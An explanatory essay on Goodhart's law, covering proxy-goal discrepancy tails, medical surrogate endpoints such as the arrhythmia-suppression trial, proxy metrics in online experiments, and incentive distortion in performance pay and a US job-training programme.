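Suppose a test is perfect except that a clerk mistakenly adds 20 marks to one paper in 10,000, regardless of what the pupil knows. Knowledge has a variance of 4, as before, and the correlation between score and knowledge across all pupils is 0.995. If the school admits everyone who scores above 5, their knowledge averages about 5.6. If it raises the cut-off to 10, the average drops to about 0.03, because only about three pupils in ten million know enough to score above 10 without the extra marks, and nearly everyone admitted is there because of the clerk's mistake.

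A mistake of fixed size stops being enough once the cut-off is high enough, and knowledge starts to matter again. With a heavy-tailed discrepancy, there is always a larger error that could have produced the score. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove two results about this, both assuming that goal and discrepancy are independent:

- If the discrepancy has a heavy tail and the goal's tail is sufficiently lighter, then as the cut-off rises, the average goal of those selected returns to the average of the whole population.
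- If the discrepancy's tail falls off faster than any exponential and the goal has no upper limit, the average goal rises without limit.

"Catastrophic" is a strong word for the first result, in which selection ends up no better than a lottery. Selection can't do worse than a lottery if the discrepancy is independent of the goal, because a pupil who knows more needs less luck to clear the cut-off. The pupils who clear it therefore know at least as much, on average, as pupils in general.

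El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where pushing the proxy further is useless for the goal, from a strong one, where it is harmful. Which one applies depends on whether pupils who needed more luck to reach the cut-off also overshoot it by more. If knowledge lies between 0 and 1 and the cut-off is 10, every admitted pupil needed a lot of luck. If luck follows an exponential distribution, the expected overshoot is the same however much luck a pupil needed. Scores among admitted pupils then carry no information about knowledge, and raising the cut-off doesn't change their average knowledge. If luck follows a power law, the expected overshoot grows with the amount of luck needed. When the density falls as the fourth power, admitted pupils with no knowledge average a score of 15, while those with the most knowledge average 14.5. Score and knowledge are then negatively correlated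 among admitted pupils, and raising the cut-off lowers their average knowledge towards 0.5, the population average. The school does worse than it would with a milder cut-off, but no worse than it would by lottery.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also suggest that selecting a share smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counter-productive, where ρ is the correlation between proxy and goal. This limit is 48% when ρ is 0.9 and 14% when ρ is 0.99. Correlation alone doesn't determine a safe cut-off, and as a general rule the limit seems much too cautious. In the clerk example it would rule out admitting fewer than 10% of pupils, although a cut-off of 5 admits about 0.6% and works well. In one of their own examples, where both goal and discrepancy follow power laws, the limit would be about 0.4%, but the harm begins only when selection is down to about one option in four million.

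### Four outcomes, and a lighter tail that does more harm

Majka and El-Mhamdi sort the possibilities by what happens to the goal as the cut-off rises:

| Outcome | Correlation among those selected | Average goal | A case where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Stays positive | Rises to its maximum | Independent, with a heavy-tailed goal and a light-tailed discrepancy |
| Benign | Falls to zero | Rises to its maximum | Goal and discrepancy both normal |
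| Weak | Not part of the definition | Stays below some level short of its maximum | Independent, with a light-tailed goal and a heavy-tailed discrepancy |
| Strong | Not part of the definition | Falls to its minimum | Large discrepancies occur mainly where the goal is low |

The definitions of "strong" and "weak" have changed since El-Mhamdi's 2024 paper with Hoang. The power-law example above, where average knowledge falls back to 0.5, is strong by the 2024 definition but only weak by the 2025 one.

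In the last row of the table, the goal and the discrepancy are no longer assumed to be independent. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, the goal follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1, and large discrepancies are likely only when the goal is small. Across all cases, the chance that the discrepancy exceeds x is 1/xᵏ (for x above 1), so a larger k means a lighter tail. They prove that the average goal among cases where the proxy exceeds a high cut-off m is about 1/mᵏ. At a cut-off of 100, that is one ten-thousandth when k = 2 and one millionth when k = 3. The average goal falls faster with a lighter tail because a discrepancy near 100 is then plausible only if the goal is extremely close to zero.

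The theorem describes a limit, though, and at moderate pressure the comparison reverses. At a cut-off of 10, the average goal is about 0.14 when k = 2 but 1.13, slightly better than with no selection, when k = 3. A score of 10 can still come from an unusually large goal, and more of the high scores do when the discrepancy has the lighter tail. Choosing between these two proxies therefore requires knowing how strict the selection will be, as well as the shape of the tails.

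Dependence can have an even worse effect if the goal has no lower limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the discrepancy averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but has a thicker tail where the goal is worse. As the cut-off rises, the average goal among the selected items falls without limit. Checking the average and spread of the proxy's error, even separately at each level of the goal, would not reveal the problem. In a toy simulation, they drew 100,000 recommendation algorithms and scored each with a measure that underestimated how addictive the content was. The measure had a 0.8 correlation with the goal. The algorithm it ranked first scored 986 on the goal, while the best available scored 56,539.

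### When the relation itself changes

The old story of Soviet nail factories, retold in *Constructing Goodhart*, is an example of extremal failure. Officials judged the factories by the number of nails they made. A factory with an oversized mould makes a few giant, useless nails, so a smaller mould would improve both the number of nails and their usefulness. But if the mould keeps shrinking, the nails eventually become too small to use. An inspector who had seen only factories with large moulds would find that number and usefulness rise together, and would see no sign that the relation later reverses.

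The two standard tests for such a change both require some measure of the goal. One is to fit the relation in the ordinary range, use it to predict the goal at high scores, and compare the prediction errors with the expected error. Hacche's test of the money equations did this across time instead of across scores. The other is to fit a relation that may change at some boundary, and check whether it predicts better than a single line. If the analyst tries many boundaries because the right one is unknown, the best-fitting one will look convincing partly by luck. This is the optimizer's curse again, so the test needs a stricter standard of significance than for a boundary fixed in advance.

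These tests need data where data are scarcest. In the normal example with c = 0, pupils with the same score differ in knowledge by a standard deviation of about 0.9 marks. Detecting a shortfall of half a mark among pupils above 10 would take roughly twenty accurate oral examinations. But only about four pupils in a million score that high, so the school would have to test five million to find twenty. Tweedie's formula has the same problem, because it requires the slope of the density where there are hardly any scores. Heavy tails make these estimates even less reliable, since one extreme case can dominate an average of twenty.

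Oral examinations are therefore more likely to catch the clerk's mistakes if the school gives them to the top scorers instead of spreading them evenly. The school would need to examine about 30,000 randomly chosen pupils to have a 95% chance of catching one mistake. But more than 99% of papers that score above 10 contain a mistake, so examining the first of those pupils would almost certainly expose one.

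Sampling the highest scorers can measure the discrepancy only at scores that someone has already reached. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and that general-purpose AI therefore needs a limit on optimisation. Their premise is hard to dispute for scores that nothing has yet reached, unless we know independently how the discrepancy behaves there. But a school can raise its pass mark slightly each year and examine the new pupils before raising it again, so that a mistake affects only one year's intake. The argument is stronger where the first failure might be irreversible, as they fear with AI.

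### Working with partial data

Majka and El-Mhamdi concede that in real settings we observe neither the goal nor the discrepancy. Their results therefore distinguish between situations that nobody can directly tell apart. As remedies, they suggest combining several proxies for the same goal and studying how common heavy tails are in practice.

Using several proxies helps most when their faults are unrelated. If a test and a teacher's rating are on the same scale and have nothing in common except pupils' knowledge, their covariance gives a, even if each has a systematic fault of its own. Combining measures can also remove rare, large errors. If each pupil sat three papers and the school used the middle score, the clerk's mistakes would matter only when two affected the same pupil, and the average knowledge of pupils scoring above a cut-off of 10 would rise from 0.03 to about 9.4. Averaging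 the three papers would work less well, since one mistake would still add almost 7 marks to a pupil's score. Neither method helps if all the papers reward the same irrelevant skill.

The tail of the proxy is easier to study because the scores are visible. The Hill estimator, a common tool, measures how far the highest scores spread out above a threshold. If the tail follows a power law, the estimate settles at a stable value as the threshold moves. Kwa and colleagues used it, among other checks, on models that score the answers of AI systems, and found mostly light tails with one ambiguous case. A light tail is reassuring, because a heavy-tailed discrepancy would normally make the proxy heavy-tailed too. A heavy tail is ambiguous, because it could come from the goal, which is good, or from the discrepancy, which is bad. In online experiments, the error is averaged over many users and is therefore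 close to normal, so a heavy tail must reflect real effects, a guarantee that schools and hospitals usually lack.

A modest sample of the goal, or of an accepted stand-in for it, is more useful than either. If the school gives oral examinations to a few hundred pupils across the range of test scores and fits a line predicting the oral result from the test score, the slope estimates (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) without the school having to separate a, b and c. The oral results can be noisy, as long as their errors are unrelated to the test score. The fit estimates the lag within the range of the sample, and applying it to higher scores assumes that the same relation continues.

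For those higher scores, a limit on the size of the discrepancy would be more useful than further curve-fitting. If the school can show that no combination of luck, speed and marking errors adds more than 3 marks, then every pupil who scores 10 has a goal value of at least 7, whatever the shape of the tails.

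## How does medicine test whether a substitute measure tracks health?

A second test or an oral examination can correct for errors that exist before anyone acts on the pupils. In medicine, a drug may change what a measurement implies about the patient's health, which is causal Goodhart. Medical statisticians have worked on this problem since the 1980s. They call the proxy a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as blood pressure, tumour shrinkage or heart rhythm that stands in for a clinical endpoint. *Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Studies* (Molenberghs, Alonso and colleagues, 2014) defines a clinical endpoint as how a patient feels, functions or survives. Researchers use surrogates because clinical endpoints can be expensive to measure, rare, or years away.

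In medicine, a surrogate diverges from the clinical endpoint when a treatment's effect on the surrogate doesn't predict its effect on the endpoint. This divergence is easier to estimate than the discrepancy ξ because the surrogate and the endpoint don't need to share a scale.

### The arrhythmia trial

After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. These patients are more likely to die suddenly. Molenberghs and colleagues put the increase in deaths from cardiac complications at almost fourfold. Maloney (1989) explains in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* that the extra beats predicted death independently of how well the heart pumped. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the extra beats, and many doctors expected that to save lives. By 1989, more than 200,000 people in the United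 States were taking one of them.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this reasoning. Full enrolment began in 1987, according to the US heart institute, after a pilot study of 500 patients. The participants had survived a heart attack, had at least six extra beats an hour, and had mild symptoms or none. Doctors first looked for a drug that suppressed each patient's extra beats, choosing from encainide, flecainide and moricizine. They succeeded with 1,727 of 2,309 patients, whom they then randomly assigned to an active drug or a placebo. Neither doctors nor patients knew who was taking which. This design favoured the surrogate because it excluded patients whose extra beats the drugs had failed to suppress.

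In their *Preliminary report* (1989), the investigators gave the results for encainide and flecainide after an average of ten months:

| | Active drug (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |
| Arrhythmic deaths and non-fatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |

That is about one extra death for every 22 patients treated. The investigators stopped this part of the trial in April 1989. Trials stopped early because of a striking result tend to exaggerate the effect, but here even the lower end of the 95% confidence interval was a 1.6-fold risk of death. Journal Watch reported a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. The trial continued with moricizine, and researchers later detected a risk with that drug too.

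The data didn't establish why the drugs killed people. Maloney mentions that such drugs can turn harmless extra beats into a lethal rhythm. The trial also can't show whether suppressing the beats does nothing for survival, or helps a little while the drugs do more harm in some other way. Beta blockers, another class of heart drug, did improve survival after a heart attack, but apparently not by suppressing extra beats. Judging drugs by how well they suppress extra beats would therefore have overrated encainide and flecainide and could have underrated beta blockers.

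### Prentice's criteria

In the same year, the biostatistician Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a formal definition. A measurement is a surrogate if a valid test of whether the treatment affects it is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the true endpoint. Statisticians usually check this using four criteria:

1. The treatment changes the surrogate.
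2. The treatment changes the true endpoint.
3. The surrogate is associated with the true endpoint.
4. Once we know a patient's surrogate value, knowing which treatment the patient received doesn't improve our prediction of the true endpoint.

The fourth criterion is the most demanding. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 10 points and, among patients on the same treatment, each point lower is associated with 0.3 months more life. The drop in blood pressure then accounts for 3 months of added life. If the drug lengthens life by exactly 3 months, the surrogate captures the whole effect. If the drug lengthens life by 4 months, the surrogate captures three quarters of the effect, and the drug adds the remaining month in some other way.

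Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin proposed using this "proportion explained" as a graded version of the criterion, partly because the original version requires a statistical test to find no remaining effect, and a small trial can easily miss one. But the proportion becomes very unstable when the effect on the true endpoint is close to zero. If the drug lengthens life by only half a month, because 2.5 months of harm by another route have cancelled most of the 3-month benefit, the surrogate explains 3/0.5, or 600%, of the effect.

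Read literally, Prentice's definition would accept extra heartbeats as a surrogate in the arrhythmia trial, since the drugs changed both the number of extra beats and the number of deaths. The fourth criterion would reject them, because fewer extra beats should have meant fewer deaths, but deaths rose.

Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about finding surrogates that met the standard. In one large prevention trial, the treated group had better blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking habits, but the expected difference in deaths from heart disease did not appear. Checking the fourth criterion is also difficult because it requires data on the true endpoint for the treatment being tested, and anyone who has those data no longer needs the surrogate for that treatment. A surrogate is useful for the next treatment, so we need to know whether its relation to the endpoint holds across treatments.

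### Correlation across patients and across trials

Molenberghs and colleagues describe a model that separates two correlations. The patient-level correlation shows whether patients with better surrogate values also have better outcomes than others in the same arm of a trial. The trial-level correlation shows whether, across trials, treatments with larger effects on the surrogate also have larger effects on the outcome. Squaring each correlation gives an R², the share of the variation in one quantity that the other accounts for. In the simplest version, the trial-level R² comes from fitting a line to a plot of each trial's effect on the outcome against its effect on the surrogate.

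Suppose six large trials compare class A drugs with standard treatment for a cancer, and six more do the same for class B. Within every arm of every trial, each extra 10 percentage points of tumour shrinkage is associated with 2 more months of life, with a correlation of 0.9. The patient-level R² is therefore 0.81 for both classes.

| Extra shrinkage from the drug (points) | Extra months predicted from the patient-level link | Actual extra months, class A | Actual extra months, class B |
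|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 15 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 20 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 25 | 5 | −1 | 4 |
| 30 | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| 35 | 7 | 4 | 7 |

The trial-level R² is 0.85 for class B but 0.09 for class A. In the fourth trial of class A, the drug shrinks tumours by an extra 25 points but shortens life by a month overall. Perhaps its toxicity shortens every treated patient's life by six months. Patients in that arm whose tumours shrank most still outlive the others by the usual margin, so the patient-level correlation stays at 0.9 and does not reveal the harm.

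In real data too, patient-level associations are often large while trial-level associations fall short of the thresholds for a valid surrogate, according to *Evaluation of Individual and Trial Level Association Metrics* (2026). Agencies that decide which treatments to pay for therefore give most weight to trial-level evidence, then to patient-level association, and least to biological plausibility, according to *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* (2025).

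### How large an effect is enough?

Doctors can't judge a new drug from an R², so Burzykowski and Buyse proposed the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts some benefit in the true endpoint. To find it, we fit the line through the past trials and draw a 95% prediction interval around it, which shows where the result of a new trial is likely to fall. The threshold is the point where the lower edge of this interval crosses zero.

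For class B, the lower edge rises above zero at about 16 points of extra shrinkage. We can therefore predict that a new drug of this class lengthens life if it shrinks tumours by 20 points more than standard treatment, but not if it shrinks them by only 12 points more, even though the fitted line predicts a gain of about two months at 12. For class A, the lower edge never rises above zero, so no amount of shrinkage would be enough to predict longer life.

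Six trials are very few. *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment* (2026) explains that Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care uses cut-offs that take this into account. A surrogate is highly reliable if the 95% confidence interval for the trial-level correlation lies entirely above 0.85, and invalid if it lies entirely below 0.70. The interval runs from about 0.44 to 0.99 for class B, and from about −0.67 to 0.90 for class A. Both classes would therefore count as uncertain, even though their estimated correlations differ widely.

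Molenberghs and colleagues faced this shortage with five trials of the schizophrenia drug risperidone. They wanted to know whether a detailed symptom scale could stand in for the doctor's overall judgement of improvement. Since a line fitted to five points is unreliable, they also treated each of the 176 investigators as a separate small trial, which consistently gave lower R² values than the five trials did. In one set of analyses, the trial-level R² was about 0.5, with an interval from roughly 0.2 to 0.8.

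### The surrogate paradox

A treatment can improve a surrogate that is positively associated with the outcome and still make the outcome worse. *Criteria for surrogate end points* (Chen, Geng and Jia, 2007) named this the surrogate paradox and showed that it can occur even with surrogates that meet several of the formal definitions.

A drug can raise the average surrogate value and still shorten patients' lives on average, even if it isn't toxic. Suppose 100 patients start with the same surrogate value, and each extra unit lengthens every patient's life, by one month for 80 of them and by ten months for the other 20. A drug raises the surrogate by one unit in the first group, lowers it by one unit in the second, and has no other effect. The average surrogate value rises by 0.6 units, but the first group gains 80 months in total and the second loses 200, so the average patient loses 1.2 months.

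*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions, taken from work by Parast and colleagues, that together rule the paradox out. They assume that higher values are better for both the surrogate and the outcome:

- Patients with higher surrogate values are more likely to exceed any given level of the outcome.
- Treated patients are at least as likely as untreated ones to exceed any given level of the surrogate.
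- Among patients with the same surrogate value, treated patients are at least as likely as untreated ones to exceed any given level of the outcome.

If all three conditions hold, treatment shifts patients towards higher surrogate values (the second condition), and that shift improves outcomes (the first). Treatment also does no harm at any given surrogate value (the third), so it can't make outcomes worse overall. The drug in the example violates the second condition because it leaves 20 patients below a level that everyone would have reached without it.

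In the arrhythmia trial, where fewer extra beats count as a better surrogate value, the first two conditions probably held, so the third must have failed. It can fail even when a drug does no damage, although that wouldn't explain the extra deaths in this trial. Suppose scar tissue causes both extra beats and deaths, and the drug suppresses the beats but leaves the scar. The drug is then useless, and a treated patient with few extra beats may have a large scar, while an untreated patient with equally few probably has a small one.

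Researchers can check the second condition with surrogate data alone. Checking the third for a new drug requires waiting for the final outcome, which they use the surrogate to avoid. Until then, they can only assume that the new drug resembles earlier ones.

### What surrogates have predicted in approved drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can grant a drug full approval based on its effect on a surrogate known to predict clinical benefit, or accelerated approval if the surrogate is only "reasonably likely" to predict it. *A review of evidence supporting amyloid beta reduction as a surrogate endpoint* (2026) counts more than 300 drugs approved by the accelerated route.

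Many cancer drugs approved on surrogate measures have not been shown to extend survival. *Evaluating Food and Drug Administration approved gastrointestinal cancer drugs* (2025) covers 67 trials behind two decades of approvals, and 28 of those trials used a surrogate as the primary outcome. Survival improved in 11 of the 28, but the improvement was statistically significant in only seven. Researchers measured quality of life in 21 of the 28 and found an improvement in five. *Uncertain magnitude of benefit* cites a review in which only 14% of cancer drugs approved on surrogates later showed longer survival.

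These figures show that approval on a surrogate often leaves the benefit to patients unproven, but they don't show that the remaining drugs failed to lengthen life. A trial large enough to detect slower tumour growth may be too small to detect a difference in survival, and patients in the comparison group may later switch to the new drug, which can hide a survival benefit. The counts also cover only approved drugs, so they aren't enough to calculate a trial-level R², which also requires data on drugs with weak effects on the surrogate.

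Survival is itself an incomplete proxy for what patients want. Of the 39 gastrointestinal trials that used survival as a primary outcome, 35 reported quality of life, which improved in 12 of them, or about a third. It improved in about a quarter of the surrogate trials that measured it. The median gain in survival was 2.1 months, so for some patients, side effects could matter as much as the extra time.

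### Proxy metrics in online experiments

Technology firms face a similar problem with their A/B tests. A firm's "north star" is the outcome it ultimately cares about, such as long-term revenue. It often changes too little or too slowly for a two-week experiment to detect, so the firm looks for a proxy metric that responds sooner. *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) reports that proxies that are more sensitive in the short term tend to be worse at detecting movements in the long-term north star.

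Each past experiment serves as one clinical trial, with effects on both the proxy and the north star. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023), which cites Prentice's work, uses these experiments to find the best weighted combination of several metrics. *Powerful A/B-Testing Metrics and Where to Find Them* (2024) uses them to estimate how often a metric gives a false alarm, misses a real change, or points in the wrong direction, which is the online counterpart of the surrogate paradox.

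A simple plot of past experiments can be misleading because both metrics come from the same users. Suppose the true effects on the two metrics are unrelated, but noise adds as much variance to each estimate as the true effects do, and the noise in the two estimates has a correlation of 0.8. The estimated effects will then have a correlation of 0.4, entirely because the metrics are correlated across users. The model that Molenberghs and colleagues describe avoids this by estimating the correlation across users separately from the correlation between true effects across experiments.

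A firm can also combine the proxy with the north star. In *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, Chou (2026) of Netflix proposes a weighted average that gives more weight to the north star in more powerful experiments and more weight to the proxy when the proxy is better. A standard rule for combining independent estimates shows why. If the proxy predicts the effect on the north star with a standard error of 1, and the direct estimate has a standard error of 3, the proxy should get 90% of the weight. With nine times as many users, the direct estimate's standard error falls to 1. If the proxy's error comes from its imperfect relation to the north star, extra users don't reduce it, and the two should get equal weight. Chou also concludes that firms with better proxies should run more, smaller experiments.

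These methods need many randomised interventions, a final outcome that people accept, and researchers willing to wait for that outcome at least some of the time. Large firms run many experiments, but the final outcome they choose may leave out much of what matters to users. In medicine, survival is a more widely accepted outcome, but there are few trials of any one kind of drug. A government that introduces a single national target usually has only one intervention, which it didn't randomise.

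### When the class of treatment changes

Even a long record of trials supports a substitute measure only for the kinds of treatment tested. Prentice warned that a measure based on blood pressure might serve for comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Cholesterol has a similar limit as a substitute measure. Hormone replacement therapy lowered cholesterol in postmenopausal women but increased cardiac events in a randomised trial.

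In the invented cancer example, pooling all twelve trials gives a trial-level R² of 0.31, which describes neither class. Analysing each class separately avoids this but leaves only six trials in each. *A Bayesian hierarchical meta-analytic method for modelling surrogate relationships* (2019) describes a compromise: estimating a separate relation between surrogate and outcome for each class, while using some data from the others. This helps if the classes are similar, which is hard to know for a new class with no survival data. Molenberghs and colleagues add that deciding what counts as a class takes clinical judgement as well as statistics.

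A surrogate's failure in one group of patients also may not carry over to another. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026) argues that doctors wrongly extended the arrhythmia trial's result from heart attack survivors to patients with quite different heart conditions, for whom there was no direct evidence of harm.

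## Does a performance measure lose meaning once pay depends on it?

The drugs in the arrhythmia trial broke the link between extra heartbeats and survival, although no patient was trying to improve a measurement. Employees and public agencies often do try to improve one. Once a measure brings them money, they have a reason to raise it in whatever way is easiest for them, whether or not that serves the goal. A measure is activated when it begins to carry rewards or penalties. Economists have modelled how people respond to activation, and they look for divergence by examining how the statistical association between the measure and the goal changes afterwards.

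### Paying for one task among several

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, wanted to explain why so many employers pay a fixed wage even where they could measure output well. In the standard models an employee had a single task, and the main reason to keep bonuses small was that they make income uncertain. Holmstrom and Milgrom gave the employee several tasks, so that a bonus also affects how the employee divides attention among them. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers by test scores. Critics feared that teachers would teach the narrow skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills. A factory that pays by the piece may likewise get more pieces of lower quality, or badly maintained machines.

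*The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues, 2011), a book about US job-training programmes, uses a simple version of this model. With two tasks, an employee puts effort e₁ into one and e₂ into the other, and

G = v₁e₁ + v₂e₂ and M = m₁e₁ + m₂e₂.

Each unit of effort eᵢ on task i adds vᵢ to the goal G and mᵢ to the proxy M. Suppose effort costs the employee ½(e₁² + e₂²), so that each extra hour on a task is more tiring than the last. If the employer pays a bonus b for each unit of the proxy, the employee's best choice is e₁ = bm₁ and e₂ = bm₂. The ideal efforts are e₁ = v₁ and e₂ = v₂.

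Suppose a teacher can spend extra hours explaining ideas or drilling exam technique. An hour of explaining adds 2 units to pupils' knowledge and 1 mark to their test score, while an hour of drilling adds 1 unit and 2 marks. Everything in the table, including the teacher's effort, is in units of knowledge.

| Bonus per mark | Hours explaining | Hours drilling | Knowledge gained | Cost of effort | Net gain |
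|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 0 |
| Ideal effort | 2 | 1 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The best bonus is 0.8, and it achieves only 64% of the ideal net gain. Doubling the bonus eliminates the gain. Pupils' knowledge keeps rising as the bonus grows, so a school that looked only at knowledge would see no problem. The loss comes from having to compensate the teacher for long hours of drilling.

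*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes a performance measure by two numbers, one of which is its distortion. Distortion can be pictured as the angle between an arrow for the goal and an arrow for the proxy. For example, if the goal's arrow runs from the origin to (2, 1) and the proxy's runs from the origin to (1, 2), the angle is about 37 degrees and its cosine is 0.8. In this model, the best bonus achieves a share of the ideal net gain equal to the square of the cosine, which is 0.64 here. At a right angle the share is zero, and beyond a right angle any bonus worsens performance on the goal.

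The angle would stay the same if the test awarded ten marks where it now awards one, so it avoids the problem of converting marks into knowledge. But to calculate it, the school would have to know how every possible action by the teacher affects both the score and the pupils' knowledge, and how much effort each action takes.

Baker's other number is risk, which comes from luck in the measure. Suppose the school could pay teachers by an oral examination that rewards explaining and drilling in the right proportions but depends heavily on the examiner's mood. Teachers who dislike uncertainty will want extra pay for accepting it. If that extra pay is 5b², the best bonus b is a third and the net gain is only 0.83. The distorted test is a better basis for pay than this examination if the test involves no luck.

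In these examples, a bonus increases both kinds of teaching, because time spent drilling doesn't make explaining more tiring. Holmstrom and Milgrom focus on tasks that compete for the same attention. Suppose a teacher on a fixed wage is happy to work 30 extra hours a term and divide them however the school asks. If the teacher cares only about total hours, even a tiny bonus for marks makes it worthwhile to spend all 30 on drilling. If pupils need both kinds of teaching, the school should pay no bonus. More generally, the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentives should be for any task that competes with it. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving one employee the easily measured tasks, with strong incentives, and another employee the rest.

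The job-training book calls drilling of this kind marginal misallocation, because it does some good but takes up too much of the teacher's effort. A bonus can also provoke worse responses. Accounting manipulation raises the proxy without using resources or affecting the goal, as when a manager changes only the date on which a firm reports some income. An employer who knows the size of the manipulation can subtract it from the score. Gaming raises the proxy while damaging the goal or wasting effort, so subtracting the inflated part of the score doesn't undo the harm.

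### Why a good record can mislead

Sloof and van Praag (2014), following Baker, argue in *Testing for Distortions in Performance Measures* that a performance measure should be judged by whether an employee's actions move the measure and the goal in the same way. Firms and researchers often judge it instead by how well it has correlated with the value of the firm, but that correlation may reflect something else. In their example, client satisfaction may be a good sign of how much a salesperson contributes until the salesperson's pay depends on it and giving products away becomes an easy way to please clients.

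A measure with a good record can still be highly distorted. Suppose that pupils' knowledge varies between schools only because of their backgrounds, with a variance of 9, and that test scores equal knowledge plus luck, which has a variance of 1. There is no bonus, and all teachers work in the same way. The correlation between scores and knowledge is then 9/√(9 × 10), or 0.95. Because no school yet drills more than any other, the correlation would be the same whether drilling improves pupils' knowledge, does nothing for it or damages it, so the record contains no information about the angle.

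A low correlation can be just as misleading. If luck had a variance of 81, the correlation between scores and knowledge would be only 0.32. But if everything a teacher could do to raise scores raised knowledge equally, the test would have no distortion, and its only fault would be risk.

### Comparing the association before and after activation

If distortion is invisible until people respond to the measure, one way to find it is to wait until they do. Courty and Marschke (2008), in *A General Test for Distortions in Performance Measures*, proposed estimating how the association between the measure and the true goal changes when the measure is introduced. Sloof and van Praag set out the test as two criteria:

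- If the correlation between measure and goal falls when the measure gets more weight in pay, the measure is distorted.
- If the covariance falls as well, and incentives as a whole have not weakened, people are gaming the measure.

Covariance shows how much two quantities move together in their own units. Dividing it by both standard deviations gives the correlation.

Suppose the schools introduce a bonus and teachers start to drill. Some teachers find drilling easier than others, so the marks gained from it vary between schools. These gains have a variance of 6 and are unrelated to the pupils' backgrounds. The effect of the bonus depends on how much knowledge comes with each of these extra marks. The slope in the table is the difference in knowledge that goes with a one-mark difference in score. Sloof and van Praag also use this slope as a check.

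| | Correlation | Slope | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the bonus | 0.95 | 0.90 | 9 |
| Each mark adds 1 unit of knowledge | 0.97 | 0.94 | 15 |
| Each mark adds half a unit | 0.93 | 0.75 | 12 |
| Each mark adds nothing | 0.75 | 0.56 | 9 |
| Each mark costs half a unit | 0.46 | 0.38 | 6 |

When drilling adds as much to knowledge as to scores, the association becomes stronger. When it adds only half as much, the correlation falls but the covariance rises, because schools that drill more still have more knowledgeable pupils. The covariance falls only in the last row, where drilling does harm. In this example, the second criterion would therefore miss drilling that wastes time but does no harm.

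The proviso about incentives matters because the covariance can fall without any gaming. Perhaps the schools used to pay for good inspection reports, and the teachers who responded most to that payment raised both knowledge and scores. If their response contributed 3 to the covariance, the covariance falls by 3 when the schools abolish the payment.

The test can be used without knowing how people manipulate the measure, which is a great advantage, and the correlation doesn't require a common scale. But the test needs data on both the measure and the goal from before activation, when there may have been little reason to collect them. It also depends on people responding differently from one another. If every school gained ten marks from useless drilling, scores would be badly inflated, but neither the correlation nor the covariance would change.

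### A job-training programme with budget rewards

Courty and Marschke applied their test to a US programme created by the Job Training Partnership Act of 1982. More than 620 local centres trained disadvantaged people for work, and those that did well on official measures received modest budget increases (Courty and Marschke, 2003, *Making Government Accountable*). Early measures included the share of trainees who had a job on the day they left the programme, and their hourly wage. The goal was for the training to raise trainees' earnings over the rest of their working lives. Someone who would have found the same job anyway therefore improved the official figures without contributing to the goal.

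Courty and Marschke found evidence "consistent with the existence of distortions", which Sloof and van Praag describe as weak support. The weak result is hard to interpret because the rewards may have done little damage, or the measures may have been so weakly related to the goal from the start that there was little association to lose.

*Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2011) examines the second possibility using a randomised experiment on the programme. At 16 centres, researchers randomly divided accepted applicants into a group that could use the programme and a group that was barred from it for 18 months. The difference between the two groups' later earnings estimates the programme's effect. This is a much better measure of the goal, but according to *Making Government Accountable*, the experiment took seven years and cost more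 than $21 million by one estimate, so no agency could assess its centres that way every year.

An experiment gives average effects for groups, not for individuals. Heckman and colleagues therefore sorted the adults into 43 overlapping subgroups by characteristics such as age, education, recent work, receipt of welfare and training centre. For each subgroup, they calculated the experimental effect on earnings and employment, and the average result on the official measures. They checked whether the subgroups with the best official results were also the ones the programme had helped most. This resembles the plots of trial-level effects in medicine, except that the official measures recorded how trainees were doing after the training, not how much it had helped them.

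Official results were a poor guide to who had benefited. Heckman and colleagues ran 32 regressions, using four official measures and four outcomes for each sex, and no measure explained more than about 12% of the variation in the programme's effects. In 20 of the 32 regressions, including 15 of the 16 for women, better official results went with smaller effects. Among women, for example, a subgroup whose average wage on leaving was a dollar an hour higher gained about $578 less over 18 months.

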